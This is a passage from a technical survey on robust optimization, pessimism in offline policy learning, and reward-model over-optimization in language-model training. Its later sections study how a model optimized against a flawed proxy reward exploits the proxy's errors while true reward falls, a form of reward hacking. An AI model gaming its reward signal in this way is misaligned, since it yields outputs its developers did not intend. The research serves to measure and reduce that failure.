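When the reward is not smooth, the regret of empirical optimization may shrink only at the rate 1/√n. Lam cites examples by Duchi and Namkoong in which DRO with a chi-squared set improves the rate to 1/n. Yang and Yuan show that this improvement is not possible in general. For linear problems with normally distributed data, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of unknown means, they prove that no method can beat the 1/√n rate across all means close to a point where the best decision jumps. Lyu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) similarly prove in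 *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems* that the regret of empirical optimization shrinks at the best possible rate for inventory problems.

DRO can improve a choice among separate options when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose one option is known to be worth 0, and the estimates of 100 others have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the 100 are all truly worth −1, empirical optimization almost always picks one of them and has a regret of 1. Deducting 3.28 standard errors from each estimate, the penalty from the previous section for 100 options, reduces the expected regret to about 0.001. If the 100 are instead worth +1, empirical optimization has no regret, but the penalized rule picks the known option 32 percent of the time and has an expected regret of 0.32.

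This protection follows from a short general proof. If no option's claimed value exceeds its true value, the chosen option is worth at least its claimed value, which is at least the best option's claimed value because the rule picks the highest. The regret is therefore at most the gap between the best option's true and claimed values, however noisy the other options are. This bounds the regret but doesn't prove that DRO beats empirical optimization, as the case with +1 shows. Bayesian shrinkage with a correct prior does at least as well as DRO on average, and in the earlier example with unequal noise, DRO chose wrongly at every radius.

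Another reason for caution is that the future may differ from the past. DRO provably helps here, almost by definition, because it chooses the decision with the best worst case over the ambiguity set. Suppose the forecaster's true distribution is exponential but may later change by a chi-squared divergence of up to 0.04. The worst change lowers the expected reward from −100 to −156.6 for a forecast of 10, and from −101 to −154.8 for a forecast of 11. Forecasting 11 instead of 10 therefore gains 1.8 in the worst case and loses 1 if nothing changes. Which forecast is better depends on how likely a harmful change is, and the ambiguity set does not include that probability.

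Yang and Yuan also allow the distribution to vary within a KL set whose radius is proportional to 1/n, but the data and the future outcomes come from the same distribution in the set. Empirical optimization can then have needlessly high regret if extreme observations are fairly common and the best decision hardly changes when the unknown means shift slightly, because this stability makes very low regret possible. In one class of examples, the best achievable worst-case regret shrinks like 1/n², while empirical optimization's shrinks only like 1/n. Rare data sets with extreme values cause most of the excess. Limiting how far extreme values can move the average restores the best rate without a worst-case objective.

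### Gains from additional information

Larger improvements are possible when the decision-maker knows which family of distributions the data come from. The decision-maker can then estimate the family's parameters and choose the best decision for the estimated distribution. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that, in large samples, this method beats empirical optimization in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that its probability of exceeding any given level of regret is no higher.

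For example, suppose a shop wants to stock enough to meet demand on 90 percent of days, and it knows that demand is exponential. If it estimates average demand and multiplies it by 2.30, its expected regret is about 41 percent lower than if it used the 90th percentile of observed demand, and this relative advantage does not fade as data accumulate. If demand is not exponential, the order can remain wrong however much data the shop collects. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the ranking of the methods reverses when the assumed family of distributions is wrong and there is enough data.

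*Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) shows that other kinds of side information can reduce the leading term of the regret. For instance, a forecaster might observe a second quantity whose true average is known. If its average in the data is too high, the average of ξ is probably too high too, and the forecaster can correct it. If the two quantities have a correlation of 0.8, the correction reduces the expected regret by 64 percent. The side information can be imperfect, as long as its error shrinks faster than 1/√n.

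## Simulations and historical data from operations research

Lam's theorem compares methods when data are plentiful, so it is little help to an investor with 30 yearly returns. Simulations can test the methods on small samples. The researcher picks a true distribution, draws many small data sets from it, and compares the value each method estimates for its choice with that choice's true value.

### A simulated market with ten assets

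Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, simulated ten assets with average yearly returns from 3 to 30 percent, where the assets with higher returns are also riskier. The investor has 30, 300 or 3,000 past observations and wants a high value of

average return + 10 × average return in the worst 20 percent of cases.

With their Wasserstein set, DRO maximizes this score on the data minus a penalty of 51ε times the largest portfolio weight, where ε is the set's radius. The factor is 51 because a loss in the worst fifth of cases counts once in the score's first term and 50 times in its second. At a radius of 0.01, the penalty is therefore 0.51 for a portfolio with a single asset and 0.051 for one split equally among all ten. As the radius grows, the portfolio approaches equal weights, which require no estimates.

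In simulations with 200 data sets of each size, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found that the robust portfolio's true score improved as the radius rose from zero to a critical value, then got worse. Near the same value, the share of data sets with a safe claimed value (no higher than the true score) rose sharply towards 100 percent. They saw this in all their simulations but could not prove it. It is not a general rule, since the forecaster in the previous section had almost three times the regret at a radius that made the claimed value safe 95 percent of the time.

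An investor cannot compute the critical radius, because it depends on the true distribution. When Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose the radius from the data instead, DRO still tended to achieve a better true score than empirical optimization. DRO's estimates of that score were conservative, while empirical optimization's were too high, especially with few observations.

Usually safe claimed values do not require DRO, however. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also tested keeping the portfolio from empirical optimization and subtracting a constant, found with the bootstrap, from its claimed value. The share of safe claimed values came close to the targets of 90 and 75 percent. When they used DRO with a radius chosen in a similar way, the share was noticeably above both targets.

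Hsieh and Gan (2026), in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*, found the same rise and fall for an investor who wants the highest average logarithmic growth. They simulated ten assets 500 times with 10, 100 and 500 daily returns. At the smallest radius, DRO performed much like empirical optimization. Growth was highest at an intermediate radius, but the claimed value kept getting safer as the radius increased further.

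More robustness does not always make a portfolio less volatile. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Expected Value Constraints* (2021), a larger radius moved money into high-return assets, even very volatile ones, and away from steady, low-return assets.

In some inventory problems, the radius does not affect the choice. Suppose each unsold newspaper costs a newsvendor 1 and each missed sale costs 3. If demand changes by one unit, the cost changes by at most 3, whatever the newsvendor ordered. If demand can take any value, a Wasserstein radius of 5 adds exactly 15 to the worst-case cost of every order. DRO therefore gives the same order as empirical optimization, with a higher estimate of its cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who credit Vishal Gupta with this observation, suggest that it could explain why empirical optimization does surprisingly well in these problems.

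### Choosing the radius

One option is to use the theoretical radius at which the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95 percent probability. With ten assets, this radius shrinks very slowly as data accumulate, whereas the best radius in the simulated market shrank roughly as 1/√n. Gotoh and colleagues object more generally to choosing a confidence level in advance, without regard to the data or the objective, and see no reason to expect 90 or 95 percent to give good decisions.

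Most simulations therefore choose the radius from the data, in one of these ways:

- **Holdout.** The analyst solves the problem for many radii on 80 percent of the data and keeps the radius whose decision scores best on the other 20 percent.
- **Cross-validation.** The analyst repeats this with each fifth of the data held out in turn, averages the five chosen radii, and solves the problem again on all the data. In the simulated market, this improved the true score slightly and made the claimed value much safer than a single holdout did, at five times the computation.
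- **Bootstrap.** Each bootstrap sample misses about a third of the observations, which can serve as test data. The analyst picks the smallest radius at which the claimed value is safe in, say, 90 percent of the samples.

*On Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Mean Semi-Absolute Deviation Portfolio Model* (2024) gives a formula for computing a radius directly from past returns and the portfolio that empirical optimization would choose. Another option is to set a target for the reward and use the largest radius at which the worst-case reward still meets it.

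Holdout and cross-validation are used to choose a radius with a high average reward, while the bootstrap above is used to choose one with a safe claimed value, so the radii can differ. Gotoh and colleagues prefer to use bootstrap samples to plot the average reward against its variance for each amount of caution, then choose a point on that curve. In their breast-cancer example, the average was highest at a caution setting of 0.2. At 0.4, the average was about the same as with no caution, but the variance was almost 40 percent lower.

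Choosing a radius by its score on data also brings back the optimizer's curse, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compare 28 radii. If all 28 were equally good and their scores had independent normal errors, the best score would be about 2 standard errors too high on average. The real bias is smaller because similar radii give similar portfolios, whose scores share most of their errors. But the scores can be very noisy. With 30 observations, the holdout set contains only six, and the average of the worst 20 percent of six returns depends mostly on the worst one.

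An analyst who reports the winning holdout score as the claimed value will overstate the true value. Reporting the worst-case value at the chosen radius is safer, but the usual guarantee assumes the radius was chosen without looking at the same data. In the simulated market, tuning the radius for performance sometimes made the claimed value less reliable. The clean solution is to split the sample further and keep one part only for estimating the final value.

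Tuning can also bias a comparison between methods. *Second-order Conic Programming Approach for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Two-stage Linear Programs* (2020) reports that DRO, with its radius tuned for good performance on new samples, outperformed all its competitors in a simulated portfolio problem. Empirical optimization has no radius to tune, so if the tuning used the test samples, DRO had an advantage over it that a real investor would not have.

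### Real returns against equal weights

Hsieh and Gan also tested DRO on real prices from 2021 to 2025. Each month, they computed a portfolio of 475 stocks and one risk-free asset from the previous month's daily returns, then held it for a month. They compared DRO at five radii with empirical optimization, equal weights, and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility, both annualized.

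| Portfolio | Total return | Yearly volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical optimization | 518% | 46% | 0.95 | 38% |
| DRO, radius 0.0001 | 477% | 45% | 0.93 | 38% |
| DRO, radius 0.001 | 281% | 43% | 0.76 | 38% |
| DRO, radius 0.01 | 364% | 29% | 1.11 | 27% |
| DRO, radius 0.1 | 110% | 19% | 0.71 | 28% |
| DRO, radius 1 | 81% | 16% | 0.63 | 20% |
| Equal weights | 83% | 16% | 0.63 | 20% |
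| SPY | 98% | 17% | 0.70 | 25% |

Empirical optimization produced the highest final wealth, which is the right measure of success because the objective was logarithmic growth. DRO with a radius of 0.01 had the best Sharpe ratio, and it still beat the other monthly strategies on that ratio after Hsieh and Gan subtracted trading costs of up to 0.3 percent. At a radius of 1, DRO did about as well as equal weights, which take no computation.

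These differences are weak evidence. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45, nearly as large as the gap between the best robust portfolio and equal weights. The Sharpe ratio of 1.11 is also the highest of five results that Hsieh and Gan compared after the fact. If the five radii were equally good and their errors independent, the highest ratio would be about 0.5 too high on average. The portfolios probably overlap, which reduces this bias, but the results vary erratically between neighbouring radii, as one would expect from chance.

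Hsieh and Gan also chose the stocks with hindsight, including only those with complete prices through December 2025. This excludes companies that went bankrupt or left the stock market earlier, which probably helps empirical optimization most because its portfolios are the most aggressive. They acknowledge this and present the test as a demonstration of repeated large-scale computation, not of a strategy that an investor could have followed at the time.

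The test compares only realized returns, so it does not measure disappointment, the amount by which returns fall short of claimed values. That shortfall could be very large here. If 475 stocks had the same expected return, a daily volatility of 2 percent and independent errors, the highest average daily return after 21 trading days would overstate the expected daily return by about 1.3 percentage points.

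### When the decision changes the distribution

The ambiguity sets described so far are the same for every option. This is reasonable for a small investor, whose purchases hardly affect prices, but not for a shop that sets its own prices, because demand depends on its prices.

Suppose a shop buys goods for 3 each and has always charged 5, selling about 100 a day. It is considering a price of 8, at which it would actually sell only 35. If the ambiguity set allows average demand between 80 and 120 at either price, the worst-case daily profit is 80 × 2 = 160 at the old price and 80 × 5 = 400 at the new one. DRO therefore picks the new price, and the shop earns 175 a day instead of the 200 it would have earned at the old price. Increasing the set's radius lowers the worst-case estimate but never corrects the choice, because the set still allows the same range of demand at both prices and the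 profit per unit is higher at the new one.

If the set depends on the price, it can allow demand of 80 to 120 at the old price and 28 to 42 at the new one. The worst cases are then 160 and 140, and DRO keeps the old price. But the shop then has to know roughly how demand responds to price.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, measured the effect for a newsvendor who sets prices and order quantities for three products. They drew 25 data sets of 100 demand observations and tested the resulting decisions on 30 sets of 500 new observations. Both kinds of ambiguity set let average demand differ from its nominal value by up to 50 percent and limited the spread of demand. Rahimian and Mehrotra fixed these tolerances in advance instead of tuning them.

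The average disappointment was positive under both kinds of ambiguity set, so the claimed values were still too high. This cannot happen if the set always contains the true distribution, so the set must have missed it in at least some runs. Letting the set depend on prices reduced the disappointment by up to 65 percent and the true cost by up to 11 percent. In a second problem, choosing 5 of 10 sites for facilities that serve 20 customers, the same approach reduced the true cost by up to 7 percent. The medium and large newsvendor problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve when the set depended on prices.

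These gains are probably close to the best case, because the test demand followed the same price formula that the price-dependent set assumed. A real shop would have to estimate that formula. Rahimian and Mehrotra plot the upper end of a confidence interval for each difference, not the average, so the largest percentages may be somewhat high.

The simulated shop is unusual as well. Its budget buys at most 10 units, while average demand for the three products totals at least 30, and each missed sale incurs a penalty. With the chosen parameters, raising all three prices increases demand, because each product gains more customers from the other two than it loses through its own higher price. Higher prices therefore bring more penalties, an effect the price-independent set leaves out. The example shows that ignoring the link between price and demand can be expensive, but the 65 percent figure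 is weak evidence about ordinary shops.

### Errors that a simulation leaves out

Bennouna and Van Parys write that a decision can do worse than expected from the data because the sample is small, the measurements are noisy, or some records are wrong. Only the first of these goes away with more data. In the simulated markets above, past and future returns are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the investor observes them exactly. The simulations can show how much DRO helps with 30 or 300 observations, but not how well it works with bad measurements or a changed market.

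Such errors can change which ambiguity set works best. If every measurement is slightly off, the true distribution can have an infinite KL divergence from the data, so a KL set whose claimed value is safe in a clean simulation can fail. A Wasserstein set handles this better because it allows every observation to move a little. Bennouna and Van Parys use one set to protect against all three problems, and report that it balances risk and return better than their benchmarks on real stock data.

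A researcher can build a known error into a simulation. In one newsvendor experiment in *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025), the past demand comes from a distribution close but not equal to the one the newsvendor will face. If the newsvendor trusts the distribution estimated from past demand, regret levels off well above zero, however long the record. But the researcher chooses how far apart the two distributions are, and that choice largely determines how much caution helps.

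Historical data contain whatever errors the real world produced, but they provide only one history. Nobody can rerun the stock market of 2021 to 2025 the way Meta could repeat its experiments.

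## Pessimism for policies chosen from a fixed set of data

Past market returns show how any portfolio would have done, even one that nobody held. Most records are less complete. A hospital's files, for example, show how patients fared under the treatments their doctors chose, but not under others. To find a better policy, meaning a rule that picks a treatment for each patient, the hospital has to score candidate policies on these files. The files cover common treatments well and rare ones hardly at all, so some policies get precise estimates and others very noisy ones. A penalty for noise can therefore change which policy the hospital chooses. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from logged data without running new trials, have worked out when such a penalty helps.

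### The lower-confidence-bound rule

Suppose a log contains 10,000 trials of option A and four trials of each of 99 other options, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The average result then has a standard error of 0.01 for A and 0.5 for each of the others. If A is worth 0.5 and the others are worth nothing, the highest of the 99 estimates averages about 1.25, so empirical optimization almost always picks a worthless option.

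The lower-confidence-bound rule picks the option with the highest value of

estimate − b/√nᵢ, with b = √(2 ln(k/δ)),

where nᵢ is the number of trials of option i, k is the number of options and δ is the permitted probability of error. With 100 options and δ = 0.05, b is 3.9. The rule deducts 0.04 from A and 1.95 from each of the others, so A wins with a claimed value of about 0.46. DRO makes a similar deduction if each option gets its own chi-squared set with a radius proportional to 1/nᵢ.

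The proof in the section on better choices shows that the regret is at most the best option's true value minus its claimed value. If every estimate differs from the true value by no more than its deduction, this gap is at most twice the best option's deduction, or 0.08 here. The size of the bound does not depend on the 99 poorly tested options.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version for decisions made in sequence, such as a course of treatment. The standard method works backwards from the last step. It values each action at its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action at the next step, so it repeats the optimizer's curse at every step. With three equally good actions per step and independent errors with a standard error of 1, each step adds 0.85 to the overestimate, which reaches 8.5 after ten steps. The pessimistic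 version subtracts a penalty from each action's estimate before it takes the maximum. If every estimate lies within its penalty, then

regret ≤ 2 × (expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path).

In the simplest case, the penalty for an action in a given situation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the log contains it. The log therefore needs to cover only what the best policy would do, while many earlier theorems required it to cover every situation and action. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) had already weakened that requirement with a similarly conservative method, which in certain settings finds approximately the best policy among those that stay within what the log covers.

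Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Relative to how well the data cover the best policy, no method can beat theirs on every problem by more than a factor that grows with the number of features describing a situation times the number of steps. With 10 features and 20 steps, this factor is on the order of 200.

### Optimism has the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reach a less favourable result for single decisions. They study every rule that adds α/√nᵢ to each estimate. A negative α gives pessimism, zero gives empirical optimization, and a positive α gives optimism, which favours poorly tested options. Let n_min be the number of trials of the least-tested option. No rule can guarantee a regret below a constant times 1/√n_min, and every rule with α between −b and b, for a suitable δ, has a regret of at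 most

12 × √(ln(k/δ)/n_min).

Apart from the logarithm, the two bounds shrink at the same rate. All of these rules, from fully pessimistic to fully optimistic, are therefore close to minimax optimal, meaning their worst-case regret is about as low as any rule can achieve. Pessimism can miss a good option that has few trials, while the other rules can choose a bad one. In the worst case, either mistake causes regret about as large as the noise in the least-tested estimate.

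The rules still differ greatly on particular problems. The table shows the expected regret for the log above, in which A is worth 0.5.

| True values of the 99 other options | Empirical optimization | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One is 1, the rest are 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| All 1 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

In the middle row, pessimism almost never picks the best option but still has lower regret, because empirical optimization finds the one good option among 99 noisy estimates only about a third of the time. Pessimism has higher regret only in the last row, where any of the untested options would have been an improvement. Wang and colleagues try to reduce this kind of loss by minimizing the worst-case regret instead of maximizing the worst-case reward.

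According to Xiao and colleagues, pessimism does well if at least one good option has many trials. Optimism needs many trials of every option worse than some good one, which is a much stricter condition. In their simulations with two options, each approach was best on half of the problems. As they added options, randomly choosing a quarter or half of them to have many trials, the share of problems on which pessimism was best quickly approached 100 percent.

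Pessimism may work even better on real logs, because people tend to repeat what works, so good options are more likely than bad ones to have many trials. But if doctors, for example, rarely used the best treatment because it was expensive, a pessimistic rule will keep avoiding it.

A stricter standard than worst-case performance would require a rule to come close to the best possible result on each problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can meet this standard. For any rule, there are problems on which its regret is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another near-optimal rule.

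They then propose a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides the regret on each problem by the error in estimating the best option's value when the analyst knows which option is best. For pessimism, this ratio is at most a constant times √(ln n), where n is the total number of trials. For empirical optimization and optimism, it can exceed any constant times √(ln n). But the criterion allows high regret when the best option has few trials, which is where pessimism fails. It therefore describes where pessimism works, and someone who expects the best option to have few trials has no reason to accept it. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues also measures regret relative to how well the data cover the best policy, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

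### Counterfactual risk minimization

Counting trials per option is not enough when the right action depends on the patient or customer, because few cases are alike. Counterfactual risk minimization, which Swaminathan and Joachims introduced in 2015, uses the probability with which the old policy π₀ chose each logged action. It estimates the value of a new policy π by averaging

reward × π(action)/π₀(action)

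over the logged cases. If the new policy would choose an action ten times as often as the old one did, each logged case of that action counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased as long as π₀ sometimes took every action that π might take. A few cases with large weights can dominate it, however, and a search over many policies will tend to find one that puts large weights on lucky cases. The method therefore subtracts a multiple of the standard error of the weighted rewards.

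Suppose a website showed advert A to 9,900 visitors and advert B to 100, choosing at random with those odds. Four percent of the visitors shown A clicked, and 5 percent of those shown B. The estimated value of showing A to everyone is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.002, and the estimate for B is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.022. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.036 for A and 0.005 for B, so the website keeps A.

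DRO gives the same two numbers. Xiao and colleagues mention 2019 work by Faury and co-authors on a distributionally robust form of this method. If the ambiguity set contains all reweightings of the n logged cases within a chi-squared radius of 4/n, the formula from the section on proofs gives a deduction of exactly two standard errors. The formula is exact here because the clicks on B lie 45 standard deviations above the average, within the formula's limit of 50.

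The weights also fix a problem from the first section, where an option with three successes in three trials got no deduction. Suppose those trials come from a log of 1,000 cases in which the old policy chose the option with probability 0.003. A policy that always chooses it gets a weighted reward of 333 in three cases and zero in the other 997. A radius of 4/n is large enough to remove all the probability from the three successes, so the estimated value falls from 1 to 0.

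Deducting for uncertainty based on the standard error can fail when an action never appears in the log. A policy that always takes that action has a weighted reward of zero in every logged case, so its estimated standard error is zero and it gets no deduction. If all real rewards are positive, the policy is still not chosen, because zero is the lowest score. But if the analyst records results as losses, with negative numbers, zero is the best possible score, and the method picks the policy about which the data contain no information.

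### Chi-squared and KL penalties for language models

The comparisons behind a reward model are a log of the same kind. People usually compare answers written by an existing model, the reference model, so the reward model is accurate mainly on answers that the reference model often writes. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on such answers. For a new policy π, define

C(π) = the average of π(answer)/π_ref(answer) over answers that π gives.

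C is 1 for the reference model. It is 1,000 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives one time in 1,000, so a high C means poor coverage. C also equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of π from the reference model.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most ε√C(π). This gives a form of DRO. If the ambiguity set contains every reward function within a root-mean-square distance ε of the learned one, the worst-case expected reward of π is

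estimated reward − ε√C(π).

The same proof as before shows that the regret against any other policy π* is at most 2ε√C(π*), so the chosen policy does almost as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty proportional to C itself and proves a bound of the same form. With m comparisons, the regret against π* is at most of order √(C(π*)/m). The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5. The theorem therefore describes how regret shrinks with more data, but it can't be used to calculate the regret of a real model. The best penalty strength also depends on C(π*), which the developers do not know.

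Developers normally use a KL penalty instead, which grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. For the policy with a C of 1,000, the chi-squared divergence is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to one bad answer, which the reference model writes once in 10,000 times, and 0 to everything else. A policy that maximizes the score minus 0.1 times the KL divergence gives the bad answer 69 percent of the time. Replacing the KL divergence with half the chi-squared divergence reduces that to 0.1 percent.

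A stronger KL penalty would prevent this, but it would also hold the policy back where the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has four possible answers. In a version with 100 comparisons, the reference model gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time, a worthless answer 49 percent of the time, and two rare answers 0.5 percent of the time each. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0.

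In about 13 percent of data sets neither rare answer appears, so the reward model may get the two the wrong way round. If it does, the regret relative to always giving the safe answer depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty | Regret at a strength of 0.1 | Regret at the best strength |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Half the chi-squared divergence | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The best penalty strengths in this example can be found only in hindsight. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate example in which a KL penalty fails at every strength.

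All of this assumes that people's preferences follow from a single score per answer. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can form a cycle, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no method has a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the target policy.

The method modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO has a built-in KL penalty, and changing one function in its formula adds a chi-squared penalty. The method was tested by training a language model with one billion parameters to summarize posts, and GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline.

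| Penalty strength | Passes over the data | Win rate with chi-squared added | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The chi-squared version did not produce a clearly better model than well-tuned DPO, but a weak penalty or long training hurt it much less. Part of that advantage arises because the chi-squared version adds a second penalty of the same nominal strength, which keeps the model closer to the reference model than DPO does in the same row.

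### Best-of-n as n grows

Some of the same researchers then studied how the true reward of best-of-n sampling, which needs no training, changes with n (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*). Best-of-n returns any given answer at most n times as often as the reference model writes it, so its C is at most n. The reward model's average error on the returned answer is therefore at most ε√n.

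For 100 answers, this allows an overestimate of 10ε, compared with 2.51 standard deviations for the independent normal errors in the first section. The allowance is larger because it also covers reward models whose errors are concentrated on a few answers. For example, a reward model that overrates one answer in 100 by 10ε and is right about the rest has a root-mean-square error of ε. A sample of 100 answers has a 63 percent chance of including at least one overrated answer.

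For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough n, the regret against a policy π* is at most about

C(π*)/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and a logarithm. The first term is large when there are too few answers to include a good one, and the second is large when there are enough to include a badly overrated one. With C(π*) = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 0.2 at n = 100 and about 1, the whole range of the reward, at n = 10,000.

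Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the regret does grow in proportion to √n, and that best-of-n cannot guarantee regret below the order of ε^(2/3), whatever n is. The best possible method achieves regret of order ε√C(π*). With the numbers and simplifications above, the bound for best-of-n is lowest at about n = 160, where it is 0.19, while the bound for the best method is about 0.03.

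Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty while sampling, without retraining the model. It works in three steps:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the answers equals 1, where β is the strength of the penalty.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its own value of max(0, (score − λ)/β). Return the first one accepted.

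Higher-scoring answers are more likely to be chosen, but the top one is not always chosen. Because β controls how greedy the method is, increasing n only brings the method closer to the penalized policy. With a well-chosen β, the regret has the best possible order, and its bound does not get worse as n grows.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a knowledge test (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, generated the answers, and four reward models scored them. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers, first for the pessimistic method, then for best-of-n with n = 8,192.

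| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-n gave worse answers than no selection. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tests. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because it ran at its best β while best-of-n ran at one very large n.

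On these tests, theory gives little reason to expect pessimism to beat best-of-n with a well-tuned n. Answers are either right or wrong, and the best policy spreads its choices evenly over the right ones, so no right answer needs a much larger boost than the others. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with the right n is close to optimal under this stronger kind of coverage.

### Judging by win rate

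In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly outperformed the pessimistic method in those tests, either in accuracy or in the number of answers it needed. They argue that the earlier theory used the wrong criterion. For open-ended tasks such as dialogue or creative writing, people only say which of two answers they prefer, and nobody observes a true numerical reward.

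Sriraman and Block therefore judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its answer is better than one from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two typical answers incorrectly. Under these definitions, they prove that best-of-n with a tuned n is optimal and that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. Doubling every score changes the chi-squared method's output but not best-of-n's, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

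Win rate also gives less reason to choose a large n. With a perfect reward model and no ties, the best of n answers beats a fresh answer with probability n/(n + 1), which is 91 percent at n = 10 and 99 percent at n = 100. With an imperfect reward model, a large n still does harm under the new criterion. To fix this, Sriraman and Block penalize a policy only for the probability it gives an answer above a fixed multiple of the reference model's probability for that answer. They prove that this version is also optimal and does not get worse as n grows.

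The two papers are consistent, because a reward model can rank typical pairs of answers almost perfectly and still lead to a poor average reward. Which theorem is relevant depends on whether the size of a mistake matters. If a new policy's answers are better than the old policy's by 0.1 in 95 percent of cases and worse by 5 in the rest, its win rate is 95 percent, but its average reward is 0.155 lower.

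## Experiments on over-optimization and reward-model ensembles

Measuring how much harm an imperfect reward model does requires comparing it with a true reward, but collecting human ratings throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. Most later experiments follow their design.

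### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues use a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to score pairs of answers, and they label the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They train a smaller proxy model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimize a language model against the proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and track both scores. The gap between the scores is the expected disappointment, but only the gold reward shows whether the optimized model has improved.

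They measure the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n they take this divergence to be ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If the starting model's reward is set to zero, the gold reward follows these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold reward of 1.25 when n is about 1,400, and declines after that. In general, best-of-n loses all of its gain when d reaches twice its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

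Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than guessing. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

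The reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that performance rises and then falls.

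The KL distance at which the decline starts varies between models, so a developer cannot assume that a distance that is safe for one model is safe for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized severely at KL distances that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

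### Why the gold reward falls

The optimizer's curse alone does not explain the decline in gold reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the expected gold reward of an answer is the posterior mean from Bayesian shrinkage. The proxy reward then overstates the gain, but a higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average, however long the search continues.

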